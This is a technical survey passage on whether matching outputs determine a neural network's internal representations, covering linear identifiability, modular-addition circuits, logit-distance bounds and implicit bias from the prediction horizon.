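Individual units have a role in a ReLU network that they lack in a linear one. ReLU acts on each unit separately, so rotating a layer's activations generally changes the outputs. A researcher who examines a ReLU network unit by unit is therefore studying parts that matter to the computation, not just one choice of coordinates among many, but those parts may not match human concepts.

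One extra unit is also enough to fix the mixed network. If one unit computes max(0, d) and another computes max(0, −d), subtracting the second from the first gives d, so the next layer can recover both properties. This three-unit network gives the right output for all four animals, but none of its units stands for "striped" or "four-legged".

Braun and colleagues describe other ways to enlarge a network without changing its outputs. One is to duplicate a unit and halve the outgoing weights of both copies. Another is to add a unit whose outgoing weights are all zero. The added unit can respond to anything, including a human concept, without affecting the outputs.

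### An elephant in the hidden layer

For linear networks with one hidden layer, Braun and colleagues worked out exactly how much freedom the hidden layer has when the network predicts as well as possible. They considered all the weights that minimise the squared error on the training data. If the hidden layer is at least as wide as the smaller of the input and output layers, these are the weights for which

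W₂W₁Σ_xx = Σ_yx

where Σ_xx records how the inputs vary together and Σ_yx how the targets vary with the inputs. This condition restricts the product W₂W₁, but many pairs of matrices have the same product.

Their first theorem describes every pair that meets the condition. The hidden layer must carry the aspects of the input that help predict the target, but it can mix them in any way that loses no information. It may also carry aspects that vary in the data but don't help predict the target, provided the next layer cancels them out. The weights for anything that never varies in the training data can take any value.

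Braun and colleagues illustrated this freedom with a task in which a network learns where items belong in a hierarchy. Each item has a random input, and its target has a 1 for every branch of the hierarchy that contains it. They picked an optimal network in which the items' hidden-layer activations form the shape of an elephant. Its outputs are as accurate as those of any other optimal network, although the shape has nothing to do with the task.

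Researchers often compare hidden layers by how similar each layer's activations are for different inputs. For each pair of inputs, they multiply the two activations of every unit and add up the products. If the columns of H are the activations for each input, the table of these similarities is HᵀH. In the plain version of the animal network, a zebra has a similarity of 1 to both a wasp and a dog. In the mixed version, both similarities are 2, so the pattern is the same apart from its scale.

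Other changes distort the pattern of similarities. Tripling the striped unit's incoming weight in the plain network and dividing its outgoing weight by three raises the zebra's similarity to the wasp to 9, while its similarity to the dog stays at 1. The outputs stay the same, but a researcher might conclude from the similarities that the network groups zebras with wasps.

Braun and colleagues call a representation *task-agnostic* if these similarities depend on which of the optimal weights the network has, and *task-specific* if the training data alone determine them. The elephant is task-agnostic. An optimal network's representation is task-specific if its activations and outgoing weights are as small as possible, measured by the sum of their squares. Items that are close together in the hierarchy then have similar activations. Making all the weights as small as possible also makes the representation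 task-specific, but the similarities then reflect both the hierarchy and the inputs.

In a linear network, even a task-specific representation does not determine the individual units. The data fix the similarities between the layer's responses to different inputs, but rotating or reflecting the whole layer preserves those similarities, and the next layer can undo the change so that the output stays the same. Replacing two units with their sum and difference is a reflection of this kind, apart from its scale.

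Braun and colleagues randomly varied a network's weights while keeping its solution optimal. The network still computed the same function, but a linear probe trained on the original hidden layer soon performed badly. A probe that works on one network may therefore fail on another that behaves identically.

### Noise in the weights

If so many arrangements are equally accurate, something other than accuracy must explain why networks often have orderly ones. Braun and colleagues examined whether order helps a network predict new data or withstand noise.

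A network can have low error on new data without a task-specific representation, because that error, like training error, depends only on the product W₂W₁. Changing the hidden layer has no effect on either error if the product stays the same. Robustness to input noise doesn't require a task-specific representation either, because the expected increase in error depends on the size of the same product.

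Noise in the weights is different because it disturbs each layer separately. Take a network with one input, one hidden unit and one output, whose two weights multiply to 1. If each weight receives independent noise with variance σ², the expected squared error for an input of 1 is

σ²(w₁² + w₂²) + σ⁴

With σ = 0.1 and both weights equal to 1, the expected error is about 0.02. With weights of 10 and 0.1, the network computes the same function, but the expected error is about 1. Noise in the input, by contrast, would affect both networks equally.

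In larger linear networks, the expected damage from noise in the weights grows with the combined size of the hidden activations and the outgoing weights. The most robust networks are those that minimise this total, and their representations are all task-specific. Braun and colleagues suggest that pressure for this kind of robustness, for example from training methods that favour small weights, may lead brains and artificial networks to share representations.

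This result gives some support to the hope that networks form meaningful features, since engineers often penalise large weights. But networks that predict equally well can lack this structure, so the support comes from how people train networks. The similarities also don't show which features a network uses. In the most robust networks, they depend only on the outputs for the training data. Suppose one linear network receives only measurements of shape and another only measurements of texture, and both give the same outputs for every training picture. If both are as robust as possible, the similarities in their hidden layers will be identical.

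Nobody has fully described the optimal solutions for nonlinear networks, so Braun and colleagues studied these networks by experiment. They trained a ReLU network with 1,024 hidden units to recognise handwritten digits, and its representation was task-specific. They then adjusted the weights until the activations for 1,024 training images formed a picture of two elephants. The network still classified each training image as the same digit as before, though the probabilities it assigned to the digits could change.

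They also altered networks trained from eight different starting points in ways that left every output exactly the same. Networks with rescaled, duplicated or idle units lost accuracy faster than the originals when the weights were noisy, but not when the inputs were noisy. Both findings match the results for linear networks.

### Two networks that draw the same skull

Braun and colleagues deliberately designed their elephants, whereas Kumar and colleagues compared networks that produce the same picture but were found by different kinds of search. Each network receives a pixel's horizontal position, vertical position and distance from the centre, and outputs the pixel's colour. Plotting a hidden unit's activation at every pixel also produces a picture, which shows how that unit responds to every input.

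One of the networks came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. A user chose one or more of 15 pictures as parents, and the program altered or combined the networks behind them to produce the next 15. The site set no target, but one line of pictures led to a skull. Kumar and colleagues rewrote the skull's network in a standard layered form without changing what it computes. They then trained a network of the same form, starting from random weights, to reproduce the skull using 100,000 steps of gradient descent, and the two skulls look the same.

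In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers, and different units correspond to the skull's overall shape, eyes, nose and mouth. In the gradient-trained network, symmetry doesn't appear until the output layer, and the 12 layers before it contain disordered patterns.

Kumar and colleagues also ran weight sweeps, in which they varied one weight, kept the others fixed, and redrew the picture at each value. In the evolved network, one weight opened and closed the skull's mouth and another made the skull wink. In the gradient-trained network, the sweeps distorted the skull in ways that made no sense to a viewer. They found the same contrast with a butterfly and an apple. In the evolved apple network, for example, one weight changed only the angle of the stem. They chose the printed examples to show each network at its best, and published all the sweeps.

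The paper describes the gradient-trained networks as having a *fractured entangled representation*. It is fractured because the network handles a single regularity, such as symmetry, in several disconnected pieces. It is entangled because things that should be independent affect one another. For example, a weight that changes the apple's size also changes its stem. The ideal is the opposite, a *unified factored representation*, which handles each regularity once and keeps independent things separate.

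A layer whose individual units look disorderly can still have orderly features in other directions, as the sum-and-difference network shows. Kumar and colleagues therefore re-expressed the skull network's activations along the directions in which they varied most, but the result looked only slightly more orderly. They also varied groups of weights along random directions, and again the evolved skull changed in orderly ways while the other skull became distorted.

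Choosing other directions in a layer can't remove all the asymmetry, because any weighted combination of symmetrical patterns is itself symmetrical. If a complete set of directions carried only symmetrical patterns, every unit in the layer would be symmetrical too, and many units in the gradient-trained network were not.

The experiment is very small, however, and each network learned only one picture. The training data contained no skull with a wider mouth, so nothing in training favoured a separate control for the mouth. Kumar and colleagues accept that a network trained on many skulls might learn symmetry as a single rule, but think it might instead become a more accurate patchwork.

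They raise the same question about language models. GPT-3 correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in all three attempts, but each time it gave 10 instead of 9 as the total of 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese. GPT-4 no longer made this mistake. It may have learned one general method of counting, or it may have learned to handle more cases separately.

The two skull networks also differ in more than whether gradient descent trained them. People chose the parents at every step in Picbreeder, so unsurprisingly some weights control things people recognise. In an earlier study that Kumar and colleagues cite, researchers used the same evolutionary algorithm but gave it Picbreeder images as fixed targets. The resulting networks had more units and connections than the originals, which suggests that aiming at a fixed output may matter more than the algorithm. On either explanation, people helped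 to select the networks with recognisable parts, and the networks trained only to match an output lack such parts.

### Clocks and pizzas

Modular addition is a better-understood test case, and it has been studied in many more networks. It means adding two numbers and keeping only the remainder after dividing by a fixed number, just as three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to do this with the numbers 0 to 58.

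The networks they studied most closely place the numbers around circles. A number a has the position (cos wa, sin wa), where w sets the spacing between neighbouring numbers. Earlier researchers had found an algorithm in such a network that Zhong and colleagues call the Clock. It adds the angles of the two numbers, and gives each possible answer c the score

cos(w(a + b − c))

The score is highest when c is the correct answer. Adding the angles requires the network to multiply numbers, which a transformer's attention heads can do.

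Zhong and colleagues found that other networks seemed to use a different algorithm, which they call the Pizza. It takes the midpoint between the two numbers' positions. On a clock face, 10 and 3 lie at 300° and 90° from the top, and their midpoint is on the line through the centre from 15° to 195°. Doubling either angle gives 30°, the position of 1, since 390° is a full turn plus 30°. The midpoint of 11 and 2, which also add up to 1, lies on the same line but farther from the centre. The area around each such line forms a pair of opposite pizza slices, so the network only has to identify which pair contains the midpoint.

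The Pizza's score for an answer is approximately

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor depends on how far apart the two numbers are, and it is zero when they lie opposite each other. On a clock face, for example, 1 and 7 have their midpoint at the centre, and so do 2 and 8, so the midpoint can't distinguish their different sums. The networks avoid this failure by using several circles with different spacings. When Zhong and colleagues left a Pizza network with only one circle, its accuracy fell to 32.8%. With three circles, the Pizza network was 91.4% accurate, while a Clock network got every sum right.

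Both networks had 100% accuracy when intact, so counting correct answers would not have distinguished them. But the Pizza network's score for the correct answer depended strongly on the distance between the two numbers, while the Clock network's did not, and Zhong and colleagues used this difference to tell them apart. The networks therefore gave identical answers without having identical outputs in the stricter sense of the animal example.

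The pattern depended on the architecture. Zhong and colleagues varied a setting from 0, where attention is fixed and uniform, to 1, where the network learns it normally. Low settings mostly led to the Pizza and high settings to the Clock, and wider networks needed a higher setting before the Clock became more common than the Pizza. Many networks fitted neither description. Among networks that answered every validation question correctly, about 34% of those with one layer arranged the numbers in circles, compared with 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers. Some of the others placed the numbers along lines or three-dimensional curves, which Zhong and colleagues did not analyse in detail.

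### One algorithm or several

Later work suggests that the Clock and the Pizza have more in common than Zhong and colleagues thought. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that both carry out the same abstract algorithm, an approximate version of the Chinese Remainder Theorem. The exact theorem lets one identify a number from several remainders. For instance, 10 is the only whole number below 91 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13.

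A prime such as 59 doesn't break down into smaller factors in this way. According to McCracken and colleagues, the networks use overlapping groups of numbers instead. Each unit is active for answers that lie near one another on one of the circles, and combining several circles gives one answer a clearly higher score than the rest. The number of circles grows roughly with the logarithm of the divisor. This account covers transformers and simpler networks with one to four layers, even though their weights carry out the steps differently.

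Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, then compared the hidden layers of hundreds of networks. They grouped the units that respond at the same spacing w. Before ReLU, such a unit's total is approximately

cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + ψ)

where φ and ψ are constants that differ from unit to unit. If φ and ψ are equal, the total can also be written as

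(cos wa + cos wb) cos φ − (sin wa + sin wb) sin φ

The sums in brackets are twice the coordinates of the Pizza's midpoint. Every unit in the group is therefore a weighted combination of the same two numbers, and the activations form a flat disc.

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found this disc in the Pizza networks and in the supposed Clock networks, including one that Zhong and colleagues had published. In each case, two directions explained more than 99% of the variation within a group of units. They conclude that the Clock, as originally described, is possible in theory but doesn't arise naturally. The Clock was the interpretation that most resembled a familiar human method, and it had seemed to explain the network well.

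These findings make the Clock and the Pizza a weaker example of different algorithms giving the same answers, but they don't show that all accurate networks are the same inside. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also trained networks that received the two numbers side by side instead of adding their positions at the start. In these networks, φ and ψ varied independently, and the activations formed a torus (the surface of a doughnut) that needed four directions instead of two. The researchers treat the disc as a flattened torus, and both shapes as instances of one general pattern.

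The disc represents 10 + 3 and 3 + 10 identically, so no probe could recover from it which number came first, while the torus keeps the two numbers separate. Networks that give equally correct answers can therefore differ in what information a hidden layer carries, as well as in which units carry it.

### The same algorithm in more or fewer units

In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) varied the training method instead of the architecture. They trained networks with two hidden layers of 256 units to add numbers and keep the remainder after division by 31. Every method that succeeded on new sums led to the same wave-based algorithm, but the number of units that implemented it varied widely.

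To measure this number, they used the size a_j of each unit's outgoing weights:

(Σ_j a_j)² / Σ_j a_j²

If two of four units have outgoing weights of size 1 and the other two have none, the equivalent number of active units is 2²/2 = 2. With a standard training method, the first hidden layer had the equivalent of about 154 active units, and about 84 units were nearly unused. Sager and colleagues then rescaled the training signal so that every unit received an equally strong correction. The equivalent number of active units rose to about 254, while test accuracy fell from 99.8% to 97.6%. In a layer of 2,048 units, rescaling raised the number from 332 to 2,046.

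The networks that spread the algorithm over more units were more robust when units were removed at random. The more concentrated networks learned subtraction about twice as fast, largely by using units that had been nearly idle. Removing one unit can therefore have very different effects in two networks that use the same algorithm.

Large language models also seem to add in more than one way. Kumar and colleagues cite research in which a Claude model added 36 and 59 partly by combining rough estimates, and they see this as a sign of fractured knowledge. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) describes a contrary finding by Feucht and colleagues, that Llama-3.1-8B, a language model from Meta, uses the same internal machinery to do ordinary sums, to find the month six months after August and to find the day five days after Wednesday. That machinery works in base 10, whereas a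 person might count through the months or days by name.

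## What matching outputs determine about the last layer

A network's outputs constrain its last hidden layer more than any earlier layer, because only one step of weighted sums separates that layer from the output. Statisticians use the term identifiability for the extent to which a model's outputs determine its internals, and they describe it by the set of internal changes that leave the outputs the same. For a large family of networks, a theorem shows that the outputs determine the last hidden layer up to an invertible linear map, which is a mixing of the units that another mixing can undo.

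### How the last layer produces probabilities

Most classifiers and language models end in the same way. The network turns the input x into a list of M numbers, f(x), which are the activations of its last hidden layer. Each possible answer y has its own list of M numbers, g(y), which are the weights into its output unit. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products gives a score, f(x)·g(y), and the probability of y is proportional to the exponential of that score:

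p(y | x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ_y′ exp(f(x)·g(y′))

*On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (Roeder, Metz and Kingma, 2020) lists image classifiers, the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3, and BERT, which fills in missing words, as members of this family. For GPT-2, x is the text so far and y is the next token.

One classifier's last layer has a unit for spots and a unit for stripes. Its output weights are (2, 0) for leopard, (0, 2) for zebra and (0, 0) for goldfish. A photograph with activations (3, 1) gets scores of 6, 2 and 0, so the probability of leopard is about 98%. A second classifier instead has units for the sum and the difference of those activations, which are (4, 2) for this photograph, and its output weights are (1, 1), (1, −1) and (0, 0). Its scores are also 6, 2 and 0, and the two classifiers give identical scores for every other photograph too.

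### Why equal outputs force a linear relation

The proof compares the probabilities of two answers to the same input. Both have the same denominator, which cancels:

log [p(y_A | x) / p(y_B | x)] = (g(y_A) − g(y_B))·f(x)

If two models always give the same probabilities, the left-hand side is the same for both, so the right-hand side must be too. In the first classifier, comparing leopard with goldfish gives 2f₁ = 6, and comparing zebra with goldfish gives 2f₂ = 2. In the second, the same comparisons give f₁′ + f₂′ = 6 and f₁′ − f₂′ = 2. Anyone who knows the output weights can solve these equations for the activations, which are (3, 1) in the first classifier and (4, 2) in the second.

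With M units, this takes M comparisons, and none of the weight differences may be a weighted combination of the others. Put the differences into the columns of a matrix L for the first model and L′ for the second. Then Lᵀf(x) = L′ᵀf′(x), and therefore

f(x) = A f′(x), with A = (Lᵀ)⁻¹L′ᵀ

If two models with last layers of the same size give exactly the same probabilities for every input, and one of them meets the *diversity condition*, then an invertible matrix A turns one last layer into the other. The same A works for every input. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) state this result, the linear identifiability theorem, in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* The diversity condition requires the differences between output weights to span all M dimensions of the last layer, and the activations that different inputs produce to span them too. The requirement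 on the activations ensures that A has an inverse.

M independent differences require at least M + 1 possible answers. GPT-2 has more than enough, with about 50,000 tokens and a last layer of roughly a thousand units. InceptionV1 has slightly too few, because its last hidden layer has 1,024 channels and its 1,000 classes provide at most 999 independent differences.

The theorem also requires equal probabilities, which is a much stronger condition than equal answers. Two classifiers can name the same animal in every photograph but assign different probabilities to the other animals. In the ideal case where two networks both learned the true probabilities P(Y | X), their outputs would be equal, and perfect prediction would determine the last layer up to a linear map. This is the strongest mathematical support for inferring a network's internals from its outputs.

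### Concepts that carry over to another model

Suppose a linear probe reads "spotted" from the first model by computing w·f(x) + b. Substituting A f′(x) for f(x) gives

w·f(x) + b = (Aᵀw)·f′(x) + b

so a probe with weights Aᵀw gets exactly the same results from the second model. In the example, the spots probe has weights (1, 0) in the first classifier and (½, ½) in the second, and both give 3 for the photograph. Two models that meet the theorem's conditions therefore can't differ in which concepts a linear probe can read from their last layers.

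Networks with matching outputs can differ in which units represent a given concept, as the two classifiers do. A ReLU architecture rules out some mixtures of units, as in the animal example, but matching outputs do not rule out any others.

*All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) extends the theorem to models that fail the diversity condition or have last layers of different sizes. The last layer of such a model can contain units that don't affect the outputs, so the paper considers only the part of the layer that does, and proves that an invertible linear map relates these parts in any two models with equal outputs. Under suitable conditions, a linear property that depends only on this part holds in all models with the same outputs or in none of them. A probe that relies on the rest of the layer may fail on another model, but what it reads has no functional role in Freiesleben's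 sense, at least at that layer.

Marconato and colleagues started from a pattern often found in language models, in which the difference between the vectors for "easy" and "easiest" is parallel to the difference between those for "lucky" and "luckiest". Within the part of the vectors that affects the outputs, two such differences are parallel exactly when the log ratio of the first pair's probabilities is the same fixed multiple of the second pair's log ratio in every context. The pattern in the weights therefore reflects a regularity in the predictions. Marconato and colleagues point out that their definitions apply equally to meaningless strings such as "1fv0sywi". The theorem can explain why models share a linear pattern, but people have to work out separately whether that pattern matches a human concept.

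Models may also share a representation that is wrong about the world. For example, two classifiers that both tell huskies from wolves by the snow could have identical outputs, and a probe could then read "snow" from both. In *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning*, Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026) use *statistical identifiability* for agreement between separate training runs and *structural identifiability* for agreement with the hidden variables that generated the data. *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process* (2024) draws the same distinction. Linear identifiability is statistical, and proving structural identifiability requires further assumptions about how the world produces the data.

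### Earlier layers

The proof works only for the layer just before the output, because earlier layers affect the scores through nonlinear steps. Roeder and colleagues compared four GPT-2 models of different sizes on about 2,000 sentences. Linear correlations between the models were much stronger at the last layer than at the three earlier layers tested.

In 2025 Nielsen and colleagues still described the identifiability of earlier layers as an open problem. Nelson and colleagues have since proved an approximate result, which again starts from models with equal outputs. It says that an earlier layer of one model matches that of the other, up to a rotation, reflection or shift, if the later layers hardly change the distances between activations. When those layers stretch or shrink small distances by a factor of at most 1 + L, the remaining mismatch is at most proportional to

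√(2L + L²)

This expression is about 0.14 for a 1% distortion and 0.46 for a 10% distortion, so the guarantee weakens quickly. Nelson and colleagues say the distortion is hard to measure in practice, though common training techniques tend to limit it. An accurate image classifier probably distorts distances a lot, since it has to give nearly the same output for thousands of different leopards.

They also tried to narrow down the remaining choice of directions with independent component analysis (ICA), a method for finding directions in a layer that vary independently. In theory, ICA can determine the directions up to their order and sign. They tested it on two separately trained copies of the image classifier ResNet-18. Reordering one copy's units to match the other's left an average error of 0.38, as a fraction of the layer's spread. The best rotation left an error of 0.21, and ICA, applied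 to each network separately, left 0.31. The two copies' units matched poorly even in the best order, and ICA found some of the shared directions but far from all of them.

### Nearly equal outputs

Separately trained models never have exactly the same outputs. Marconato and colleagues give two reasons why large language models can't all match the true distribution of text. A last layer of fixed size limits which distributions a model can express, and the exponential in the formula gives every string of tokens a nonzero probability, including the many that never occur.

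The usual measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(p ‖ p′) = Σ_y p(y) log [p(y) / p′(y)]

The KL divergence between two probability distributions is zero only when they are equal. For a model, one averages it over the inputs. With the usual training loss, lowering the expected loss is the same as lowering the average KL divergence between the true probabilities and the model's.

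Each term in the KL divergence is weighted by p(y), so answers to which the first model gives very low probability add little to the total. Suppose one model gives a photograph probabilities of 0.998 for cat, 0.0019 for dog and 0.0001 for car, and another swaps the last two figures. The KL divergence is only about 0.005, but the log ratio of dog to car changes from 2.9 to −2.9, and the proof of linear identifiability depends on these log ratios.

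Nielsen and colleagues used this weakness to prove that two models can be arbitrarily close in KL divergence while their last layers are far from linearly related. A small version of their construction has two units and four classes. Each photograph's activations are the coordinates in the table, and each class's output weights are those coordinates multiplied by a length ρ.

| Class | First model | Second model |
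|---|---|---|
| Cat | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Car | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Truck | (−1, 0) | (0, −1) |
| Dog | (0, −1) | (−1, 0) |

The second model swaps the positions of truck and dog. For a photograph of a cat, the first model's scores are ρ for cat, 0 for car and dog, and −ρ for truck. The second model gives −ρ to dog and 0 to truck. As ρ grows, both models give cat a probability close to 1, and the dog and truck probabilities, where the models differ, shrink toward 0. The KL divergence is about 0.13 when ρ is 3 and about 0.0005 when ρ is 10, while the activations stay the same.

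No linear map turns one of these layers into the other, because a linear map that leaves cat and car in place must leave truck and dog in place too. In the first model, a linear probe can identify animals by subtracting the second activation from the first, which gives 1 for both animals and −1 for both vehicles. In the second model, cat lies opposite dog and car lies opposite truck, so a linear probe for "animal" leads to the same contradiction as a linear probe for disc colour in Othello-GPT. Two models with almost identical outputs can therefore differ in whether a linear probe can find the concept "animal".

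In Nielsen and colleagues' simulation, raising ρ from 3 to 18 reduced the KL divergence from 0.89 to 0.0001, but the mean canonical correlation between the last layers never rose above 0.001. This correlation is 1 if an invertible linear map relates the layers perfectly and 0 if the layers are uncorrelated. They also proved that, on data with one correct label per input, two models can both come arbitrarily close to the lowest possible loss while having last layers this different.

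### Retrained classifiers and wider networks

Nielsen and colleagues tested whether ordinary training produces such differences by training classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They gave each network a last layer of only two units so that they could plot it. The photographs of each class formed a cluster. Some clusters, such as trucks and automobiles, were next to each other in every network, but other neighbours changed. In one network the trucks lay between the automobiles and the ships, and in another between the automobiles and the horses. These two networks had test losses of 1.19 and 1.18, but the mean canonical correlation between their last layers was only 0.55.

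This experiment shows that networks can perform equally well while arranging the classes differently. It is weaker evidence about networks whose outputs nearly match, because the KL divergence between the two networks was about 1.1, far from zero. Representing ten classes in two dimensions also forces many of them to have arbitrary neighbours.

Nielsen and colleagues then looked for a better measure of closeness. Their first proposal, the log-likelihood variance distance, compares how the log probabilities vary across inputs and across answers. If this distance is at most ε, the dissimilarity between the last layers, measured on a scale from 0 to 1, is at most 2Mε, where M is the number of units. With two units, this bound is below 1, and so informative, only when ε is below 0.25. The distance between the CIFAR-10 networks was about 1.55, which is too large for the bound to be informative.

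They used the new distance to study the effect of width in networks trained on a simpler task, classifying points on a plane by their angle from an axis. They trained 20 networks at each of five widths, from 16 to 256 units per hidden layer, and kept those with accuracy above 90%. Wider networks had closer outputs by this distance and more similar last layers, and both measures varied less from one pair to another. Greater width may therefore make separately trained networks more alike for reasons that the theorem doesn't cover.

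### Logit distance

Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, found a simpler measure that also gives guarantees. It compares the models' logits, which are the scores before the exponential, shifted so that they add up to zero for each input. If u(x) and u′(x) are the two models' lists of logits, the logit distance d is given by

d² = average over x of Σ_y (u_y(x) − u′_y(x))²

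In the cat photograph example, swapping the probabilities of the two unlikely answers, 0.0019 and 0.0001, gives a KL divergence of about 0.005 but a logit distance of about 4.2. Making both answers ten times less likely would divide the KL divergence by ten and leave the logit distance unchanged.

A small logit distance guarantees similar last layers. The mean canonical correlation between them is at least

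1 − d² / (Mμ)

where μ measures how much the first model's logits vary in the least variable of the M directions that its last layer controls. With M = 10, μ = 2 and d² = 1, for example, the correlation is at least 0.95. There is a guarantee for concepts too. If a linear probe reads a concept perfectly from one model, the best linear probe on the other has an error of at most a constant times d², where the constant depends on the first probe and the output weights.

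The KL divergence gives a similar guarantee only if no answer ever has a probability below some minimum τ. In that case

d² ≤ [4(log τ)² / τ] × KL

For τ = 0.0001, the factor in front of the KL divergence is about 3.4 million. A language model has tens of thousands of tokens, so most of them usually have probabilities far below 0.0001.

Nielsen and colleagues tested the difference with distillation, in which a student network learns to reproduce a teacher network's outputs. Their main test used computer-generated pictures of birds from 33 classes, each with one of 33 attributes, such as a particular crest colour. The teacher had learned both classes and attributes. Some students learned by minimising the KL divergence from the teacher's outputs, and others by minimising the differences between their logits and the teacher's.

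| Network | Accuracy on bird class | Accuracy of a linear probe for the attribute | Mean canonical correlation with the teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.91 | 0.92 | – |
| Student, KL divergence | 0.93 | 0.06 | 0.42 |
| Student, absolute logit differences | 0.92 | 0.75 | 0.99 |
| Student, squared logit differences | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.99 |

Guessing would give an attribute accuracy of about 0.03. The students trained on KL divergence were the most accurate networks in the table, slightly better than the teacher at naming the bird, yet a probe could recover almost nothing about the bird's attributes from their last layers. High accuracy therefore doesn't show that a network's last layer encodes these concepts.

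It is less clear that closeness in KL divergence is the cause. The students trained on logits also ended up closer to the teacher in KL divergence, so the other students matched the teacher less well by both measures. The teacher had the attributes in its last layer because people supplied labels for them. Nielsen and colleagues have not yet tried the method on language models, and they warn that matching logits could make a student copy meaningless noise in the teacher's smallest probabilities.

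Maiorca, Nelson and Locatello (2026) prove in *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models* that if two smooth language models have nearly the same next-token probabilities, small changes to an input token must affect their outputs in similar ways. They also found that, among models that share a tokenizer, pairs with closer logits were more alike in which tokens of a text had the most influence. A researcher could know all of these influences without knowing which hidden units produce them.

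### Which changes count as no change

Linear identifiability treats two last layers as equivalent if any invertible linear map relates them, but many claims about concepts need a stricter standard. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, argue that any claim that a network represents something linearly should say which transformations count as no change. They distinguish three groups:

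- *Affine maps* allow any invertible mixing of the units plus a shift. They preserve whether a linear probe can read a concept, but they can change angles and lengths.
- *Similarities* allow only rotations, reflections, shifts and a uniform change of scale, so they also preserve angles.
- *Isometries* don't allow a change of scale, so they preserve lengths too.

Researchers often use the angle between two directions to judge how closely two concepts are related. For example, the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) are at right angles, which would suggest that the concepts are unrelated. Tripling the first unit's activation and dividing its output weights by three leaves the outputs the same, but the directions become (3, 1) and (3, −1). Their cosine is now 0.8, which would suggest that the concepts are closely related. Because both versions produce the same outputs, matching outputs can't show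 which interpretation is right.

A similar problem arises when researchers treat a probe and a steering vector as the same thing. A steering vector is a list of numbers that they add to the activations to change a model's behaviour. If the probe and the steering vector are both (1, 1) in the original layer, the change of scale turns the probe into (⅓, 1) and the steering vector into (3, 1). The cosine between them falls from 1 to 0.6, although the probe still gives the same readings and the steering vector still has the same effect on the model's behaviour.

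Yao and colleagues also criticise a study by Arditi and colleagues, which reported that a single direction controls whether a language model refuses a request. Arditi and colleagues estimated one vector and used it in two experiments. In the first they added the vector to the model's activations, and in the second they removed the activations' component along it. The vector's length affects only the first experiment. Yao and colleagues accept that both experiments worked, but say that each supports a slightly different claim about the direction.

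The most permissive standard, which requires only that a linear map relate the two layers, can be too easy to meet. If a researcher compares two layers on 100 photographs and each layer has at least 100 units, some linear map will almost always fit the two sets of activations perfectly, even if the networks have nothing in common. The researcher would need to test the map on new photographs to find out whether it holds beyond the original 100.

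Training produces one particular set of weights, so the angles and lengths in that network are facts about it, whatever equivalent networks might exist. Yao and colleagues accept this objection and ask only that researchers present such facts as facts about that network. For example, the claim that a certain unit stands for "leopard" can be true of the copy of InceptionV1 that someone has examined. But that copy's outputs don't imply the claim, and extending it to other copies would require finding the same unit after retraining the network.

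## Convergence between models as evidence for shared concepts

Braun and colleagues had to adjust a network's weights deliberately to make its activations draw an elephant. Ordinary training is not a random draw from the networks that fit the data. If it keeps leading to the same features, separately trained networks should resemble one another, and people might have those features too, because they learn about the same world. This reply to underdetermination could still fail at the last step, since networks could share features that don't match human concepts.

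Some of the pressure toward particular solutions in training comes from rules that engineers add on purpose, such as a penalty on large weights. The rest is implicit bias, a tendency toward some solutions that comes from the training method and the architecture rather than from an explicit term in the loss.

### How far ahead a network must predict

Ratzon and Barak (2025) worked out one case of implicit bias in detail in *Prediction horizon shapes representations in predictive learning*. Their simplest environment is a row of S places. The network receives a place s and a move a, which can be anything from A places left to A places right, and must predict the place s + a. The longest move, A, is the prediction horizon. Each place and each move has its own input unit, so nothing in the input marks place 7 as closer to place 8 than to place 90, and the network can learn the layout only from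 which moves lead where.

Ratzon and Barak used deep linear networks, which have several layers. The activations in the last hidden layer lined up in the order of the places when the horizon was half the length of the row, but showed no clear order when the horizon was short. A network that predicts correctly over long moves also does so over short ones, so the ordered solution would have worked in both cases. Correct predictions alone can't explain why training produced it only with the longer horizon.

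Depth is part of the explanation. A stack of linear layers computes the same thing as a single matrix W, and earlier theorems show that training the stack as a classifier leads towards the smallest weights that separate the answers by a fixed margin. For a network with L layers, this amounts to minimising

(Σ_i σ_i^(2/L))^(L/2)

where the singular values σ_i measure how strongly W passes signals along each of its independent directions. Suppose that two matrices both do the job, one with singular values 3 and 0 and the other with 2 and 2. With one layer their costs are 3 and about 2.8, so training favours the matrix that uses two directions. With two layers the costs are 3 and 4, and with ten layers they are 3 and 64. Deep networks therefore have a strong bias towards doing a task with few directions.

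The prediction horizon affects whether a few directions are enough to predict the target. Ratzon and Barak examined the matrix that best predicts the target from the input by least squares. With a short horizon, the matrix's strength is spread over many directions. As the horizon grows, two directions dominate, and the leading one turns place and move into numbers and adds them. A deep network with a bias towards few directions then settles on the leading direction.

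They could not derive the number of directions for a row of places, but they could for a circle, where the first place follows the last. The effective number is

S³ / [(2A + 1)(S² + 2AS + S − 4A² − 4A − 1)]

For 100 places, a horizon of 1 leaves about 32 directions and a horizon of 10 leaves about 4. For 200 places, a horizon of 10 leaves about 9, and reaching about 4 takes a horizon of 20. In the experiments with rows, the horizon at which order appeared also grew in proportion to the number of places.

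Ratzon and Barak suggest a more general reason, which is that a bias towards simple solutions increasingly favours a rule over memorisation as the horizon grows. In a row of 100 places, there are 298 possible combinations of place and move when the horizon is 1, and 7,550 when it is 50. Memorising the combinations gets harder, while the rule "add the move to the place" stays the same.

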